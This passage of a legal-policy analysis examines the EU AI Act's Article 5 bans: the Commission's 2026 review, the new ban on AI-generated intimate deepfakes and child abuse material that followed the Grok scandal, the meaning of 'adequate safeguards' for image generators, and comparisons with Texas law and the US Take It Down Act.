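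A minimum of ten workers may not be enough to keep individual scores private. Suppose ten workers have an average stress score of 5.0, and the average rises to 5.4 when an eleventh joins the next week. The total has gone from 50 to 59.4, so if nobody else's score changed, the newcomer's is 9.4. An employer who knows who joined can work out that person's stress level, even though neither week's report names anyone.

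#### A ban on reading faces and voices, applied to text

The Garante cited the ban on inferring emotions at work, but it is doubtful that the ban covers Myndoor's plug-in. The plug-in analyses what people write, and the Commission reads the ban as limited to biometric data. *Forbudt brug af AI*, from the Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, also makes biometric data a necessary condition, so a Danish inspector would probably conclude that the plug-in is outside Article 5.

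The Italian reading is still defensible, because the limit comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. The Garante also did not need the ban to reach its result, since its warning formally rests on the GDPR and Italian law and uses the AI Act as further support. Italy has made its national cybersecurity agency the main market surveillance authority under the Act, so the warning is better evidence of how data protection authorities will argue than of how regulators will enforce Article 5.

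The case also shows that the ban's limit to biometric data matters less where other law is strict. Italian employment law bars employers from collecting information irrelevant to the job, and the Garante counts a worker's emotional state as irrelevant, whether the employer infers it from a face or a chat message. In a country without such a rule, a similar case could depend on whether the employer analysed workers' voices or only their words.

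By early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5. Companies may be obeying the bans, or authorities may have hardly begun looking for violations. New York City's poor record of enforcing its hiring law is a reason to suspect the latter.

### The Commission's review of the list

The Commission completed its first yearly review of the bans on 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act entered into force.

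The Act does not say when a practice deserves a ban, so the European Commission derived two conditions from the purpose of Article 5. It considers an addition only if both hold:

- A new or emerging practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and the current list does not cover it.
- Other EU laws leave a gap, so that a change to the bans is necessary.

Neither condition requires an estimate of how likely the harm is. The rules for adding a use to the high-risk list are closer to ordinary risk assessment, because the Commission must consider severity and probability and show that the new use poses a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. The Act therefore demands a more explicit comparison of risks before regulating a use than before prohibiting one. This makes sense if the banned practices are wrong in themselves, as the Commission maintains, but it leaves a lot to judgment,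 because a practice must also be "particularly harmful and abusive" and the Commission offers no scale for measuring this.

#### Asking governments and the public

The Commission consulted national governments in May 2025. Most of those at the meeting saw no need to change the bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. They pointed out that the bans had applied for only three months and that nobody could yet enforce them. One government suggested banning AI intended to develop or spread malicious software. The Commission thought existing laws covered this, but noted the idea for later.

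A public consultation that summer brought 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Slightly more than a tenth proposed new bans. The Commission counted everyone who did not comment on the question as satisfied with the list. But the consultation was mainly about high-risk systems, so many respondents may have had no opinion about bans, and the responses don't measure support for the existing list.

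#### Sorting 3,791 incidents

The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents from the OECD's monitor of news stories about AI. It sorted them into six categories and studied only two in detail.

| Category | Approximate share | Studied in detail? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act, such as copyright disputes and military uses | Almost half, including incidents that other EU law covers | No |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles | 10% | No |
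| Covered by the transparency duties, such as unlabelled deepfakes | Not stated | No |
| Hypothetical risks that had harmed nobody | Not stated | No |
| Related to banned practices | 20% | Yes |
| Related to high-risk uses | 10% | Yes |

The detailed study therefore covered about 1,140 incidents, about 760 of them related to bans. Some of these were already illegal under Article 5, such as emotion recognition at work. For others, the monitor's short summaries gave too little information to tell, so the Commission mostly used rough descriptions such as "a considerable number". It acknowledged that the database was incomplete and that many of the events happened outside Europe.

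These weaknesses matter less here than they would in an estimate of how often harm happens, because the Commission was looking for harmful practices that no ban covered. A few well-described cases can reveal a gap in the law, though they can't show which gaps are larger.

#### One gap and a list of things to watch

The review found one potential gap that might justify a new ban: AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The Commission had decided that the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people did not cover it, because those bans concern systems that lead people into harmful behaviour, and a woman whose face appears in a fake nude image has not been led to do anything.

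Other uses went on a list for monitoring. Several respondents wanted to ban emotion recognition in sensitive areas such as migration, where it is currently legal but classified as high-risk. The European Commission replied that no empirical evidence showed the high-risk rules to be insufficient. No such evidence could have existed, because the rules had not begun to apply. Legislators have since postponed them to December 2027, so the evidence that might lead to a ban cannot emerge before then.

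Companion and emotional-support chatbots are also on the list. The Commission thinks the bans on manipulation and exploitation may already cover the most harmful ones. Most of the rest do not fit any high-risk category, although some count as medical devices and others must at least tell users they are talking to a machine.

The same bans may already cover scams, but only if a scam causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant financial harm, and the AI plausibly contributed to that harm. A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice to make her father send €20,000 would probably meet both requirements. A company whose software helps thousands of fraudsters take €30 each is a harder case, because each loss is small. The Commission wants to see how national authorities interpret "significant" before deciding whether the law needs to change.

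### From the Grok affair to a new law

The ban on intimate images began with an international scandal in January 2026, not with the review. Users of Elon Musk's social network X replied to photographs of women and asked its chatbot, Grok, for versions without clothes, and Grok published altered images in its answers. That month the Commission opened an investigation under an existing law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its site.

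At that time the EU was already amending the AI Act, mainly to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The Commission's November 2025 proposal contained no new ban. In March 2026 the Council, where national governments negotiate, added a ban focused on "nudifier" apps and child abuse material. Parliament adopted a similar ban on intimate images that month, according to Cuatrecasas.

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, said the EU had "drawn a red line". Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* connected the deal to the outrage over Grok. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The text became law as Regulation 2026/1744, and the ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

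### What part the assessment played

The Commission published its review 13 days after the deal, so the review reported a gap that negotiators had already agreed to close. Its evidence was also much older than the scandal, as the incidents ended in May 2025 and the consultation in July 2025. The Commission had already collected this material when it wrote its proposal that November, but the proposal did not include a ban.

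The governments' change of mind is even clearer. In May 2025 most of those consulted saw no reason to add to Article 5, mainly because they had almost no experience of enforcing its bans. Ten months later they still had almost none, but they proposed an addition after seeing that Grok's users could make sexualised images of any woman with a photograph online.

The review may have had some influence before publication. Commission officials take part in the negotiations and could have told legislators that the existing bans did not cover these images. The preamble to the new law mentions the duty to review Article 5, but justifies the change by "technological and societal developments", including the widespread use of such systems. Most plausibly, the scandal led to the new ban, and the review helped explain why it was legally necessary.

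An advantage of this order of events is that the harm was easy to recognise, and legislators did not need to estimate its probability to decide that companies should not sell software for undressing strangers. Euronews (2026) reported that women and girls make up 99 percent of the victims of deepfakes, and cited research that links threats to publish explicit material with higher odds of self-harm and suicide attempts. The EU also acted quickly and had a law about six months after the scandal, whereas the review took a year and described events that had ended before it began.

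If bans follow scandals, harmful uses of AI that produce no shocking pictures won't be banned until someone proves the harm. A migrant whose application fails after software misreads her face may never learn the reason, and journalists then have nothing to report. Regular reviews could correct this if the Commission looked for evidence about such uses instead of waiting for news reports.

### What the new bans cover

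The text adopted by the European Parliament and Council applies different tests to providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make the prohibited material. A provider also breaks it if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome of the system, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

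| Case | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A website offers to undress anyone in a photograph, without asking for that person's consent | Banned because of its purpose | Banned if it uses the site to do this |
| A general image generator undresses people on request and has no filters | Banned because the result is foreseeable | Banned if it makes such a request |
| The same generator has strong filters, but a customer finds a way round them | Legal if the provider's safeguards are adequate and it corrects the fault | Banned |
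| A travel agency uses the unfiltered generator to make pictures of beaches | Banned | Legal |

Because the Act exempts purely personal use, a man who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a colleague for himself does not break Article 5, although the company that sold him the app may. Whether he has committed a crime depends on national law. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, the publication of sexual deepfakes without consent where it is likely to cause serious harm.

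#### Consent

Intimate images are legal if the person shown has consented. The consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. It must also be for that particular image or alteration, so an actor who agrees to one simulated nude scene has not agreed to a second one.

Consent must come from the person in the picture, who is often not the person using the software. According to the preamble to the EU law, an app intended for making intimate images should include a reliable way to collect the pictured person's consent and demonstrate it later. A checkbox where the user promises that the pictured person agreed would hardly be enough.

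The ban covers only realistic images, video or audio of identifiable people, and only if the material depicts intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It does not cover cartoons or virtual fitting rooms that keep the customer covered. Doctors may use AI images of an unconscious patient's body for diagnosis or treatment, as long as they follow medical and data protection law.

The ban also does not cover realistic pictures of someone in underwear or a bikini, unless they show intimate parts or sexual activity. Many of the requests to Grok were for such pictures, so Article 5 still does not cover part of what caused the scandal. A second exception covers changes to an existing intimate image that do not make it more revealing or explicit. Someone could use AI to sharpen a leaked nude photograph, or to add a heading with the victim's name, without breaking this ban, though privacy or criminal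 law may still forbid it.

#### Testing for child abuse material

For child sexual abuse material, the ban applies regardless of consent. The only exception is where national law recognises a right to handle the material, for example in a police investigation.

This exception matters for testing because a provider has to try to get past its own safeguards to know whether they work, and a successful attempt produces an illegal image. The preamble lists such tests among the legitimate activities, but the testers' protection depends on each country's law. In a country without a clear defence, the people best placed to find a dangerous fault could be prosecuted for their tests.

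### "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards

Under the final text, a provider of a general image generator can fall outside the ban even if some users create nude images without consent, as long as it had "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and corrects any misuse that it observes or that others report. This is less strict than Euronews's description of the deal, which was that developers of large models would be directly responsible if their systems were used to create such images.

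The European Union's preamble lists possible measures, including removing sexual images from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and giving victims a way to report abuse. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Providers must take into account foreseeable attempts to get around the measures.

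This wording leaves much room for argument. Article 5 itself requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images, which sounds stricter than reducing their likelihood. There is also no figure for how many failures are too many. Suppose users of one generator make 200,000 attempts a month to undress somebody, and its filters stop 99.5 percent of them. Users of a smaller generator make 2,000 attempts, and its filters stop 98 percent. The first generator produces 1,000 images a month and the second produces 40. An authority would start with the smaller company if it looked at failure rates, but with the larger one if it counted images.

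The state-of-the-art standard has a problem similar to the one with marginal risk. If every provider has weak filters, weak filters meet the standard. But the standard becomes stricter as filters improve, without any change to the law, and if a provider stops improving its filters, its product could become illegal.

Legislators had reasons not to make the rule more exact. A required list of filters would soon be out of date, and a required refusal rate would depend on which requests the testers chose. A provider could refuse 99.9 percent of crude requests and still fail to refuse most disguised ones. The rule also has to cover both a company that runs its generator on its own website, where it can block an abusive user, and one that has published its model for anyone to download. The preamble therefore makes the duty to correct misuse depend partly on how the provider released the system.

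Downloadable models will probably cause the hardest disputes. Providers are responsible for what users can do without "significant technical modification". Retraining a model to remove its refusals would probably count as significant. It is less clear what happens once somebody has put the small file of changes online, where the next user needs only to click a link. Anyone who offers the altered model as a tool for undressing people would be its provider and break the ban, but that person may be anonymous and outside the EU.

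The legislators also intended the bans to bring "clarity to providers and deployers". As Cuatrecasas notes, the text is more detailed than the Council's and Parliament's starting positions. It is fairly clear about software sold for undressing people. For general image generators, where the maximum fines would be largest, the Commission will probably have to explain in guidelines or decisions what counts as adequate.

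In practice, the new ban requires providers of image generators to carry out something close to the risk management in Article 9, a year before the duties for hiring software begin. An ordinary image generator is not a high-risk system, so its provider otherwise had no such duty under the Act's rules for AI systems.

The AI Office would probably handle another case like Grok's, since companies in the same group run the chatbot, develop its model and own the platform. National authorities would usually handle a small undressing app built on somebody else's model. The authorities can order the app off the market, but that helps little if its owners ignore the order and open a new website under another name.

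### Intent in Texas, publication under US federal law

Texas chose a test that is much easier for companies to pass. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves or others. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent. The CV-ranking program penalised parental leave by mistake, so its developer would not have broken this law, even if the program had excluded most of the parents who applied.

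The Texan ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material is narrower than the European one because it covers only people who develop or distribute an AI system with the sole intent of producing such material. The ban would apply to an app sold for that purpose, but a general image generator without filters has many other purposes, so its developer could probably avoid liability under this law.

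Texas also rewards companies for assessing risk. A company can defend itself if it discovered the violation through its own testing, or through an internal review while substantially following NIST's risk management framework or a similar one. This gives the voluntary framework some legal value, although a company with no bad intent has little need of the defence. The state's attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

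US federal law focuses on what people do with the images. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic ones made with AI. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The law does not require the company that made the software to prevent it from generating them.

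| Law | What the ban depends on | Would the maker of an unfiltered general image generator break it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban, for providers | Purpose, or foreseeable results without adequate safeguards | Yes |
| EU ban, for deployers | The purpose of the use | Only if it makes the images itself |
| Texas's AI law | The developer's or distributor's sole intent | Probably not |
| US Take It Down Act | Publication, and failure to remove images on request | Not by making the software |

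A rule based on intent is more predictable for an honest developer, who knows what the product is for and does not have to guess which filters a regulator will consider adequate. It is also harder to enforce, because a prosecutor in Texas has to prove what the developer intended, which may require internal messages or witnesses. An EU authority can collect much of its evidence by sending requests to the image generator and counting how many get past its filters.
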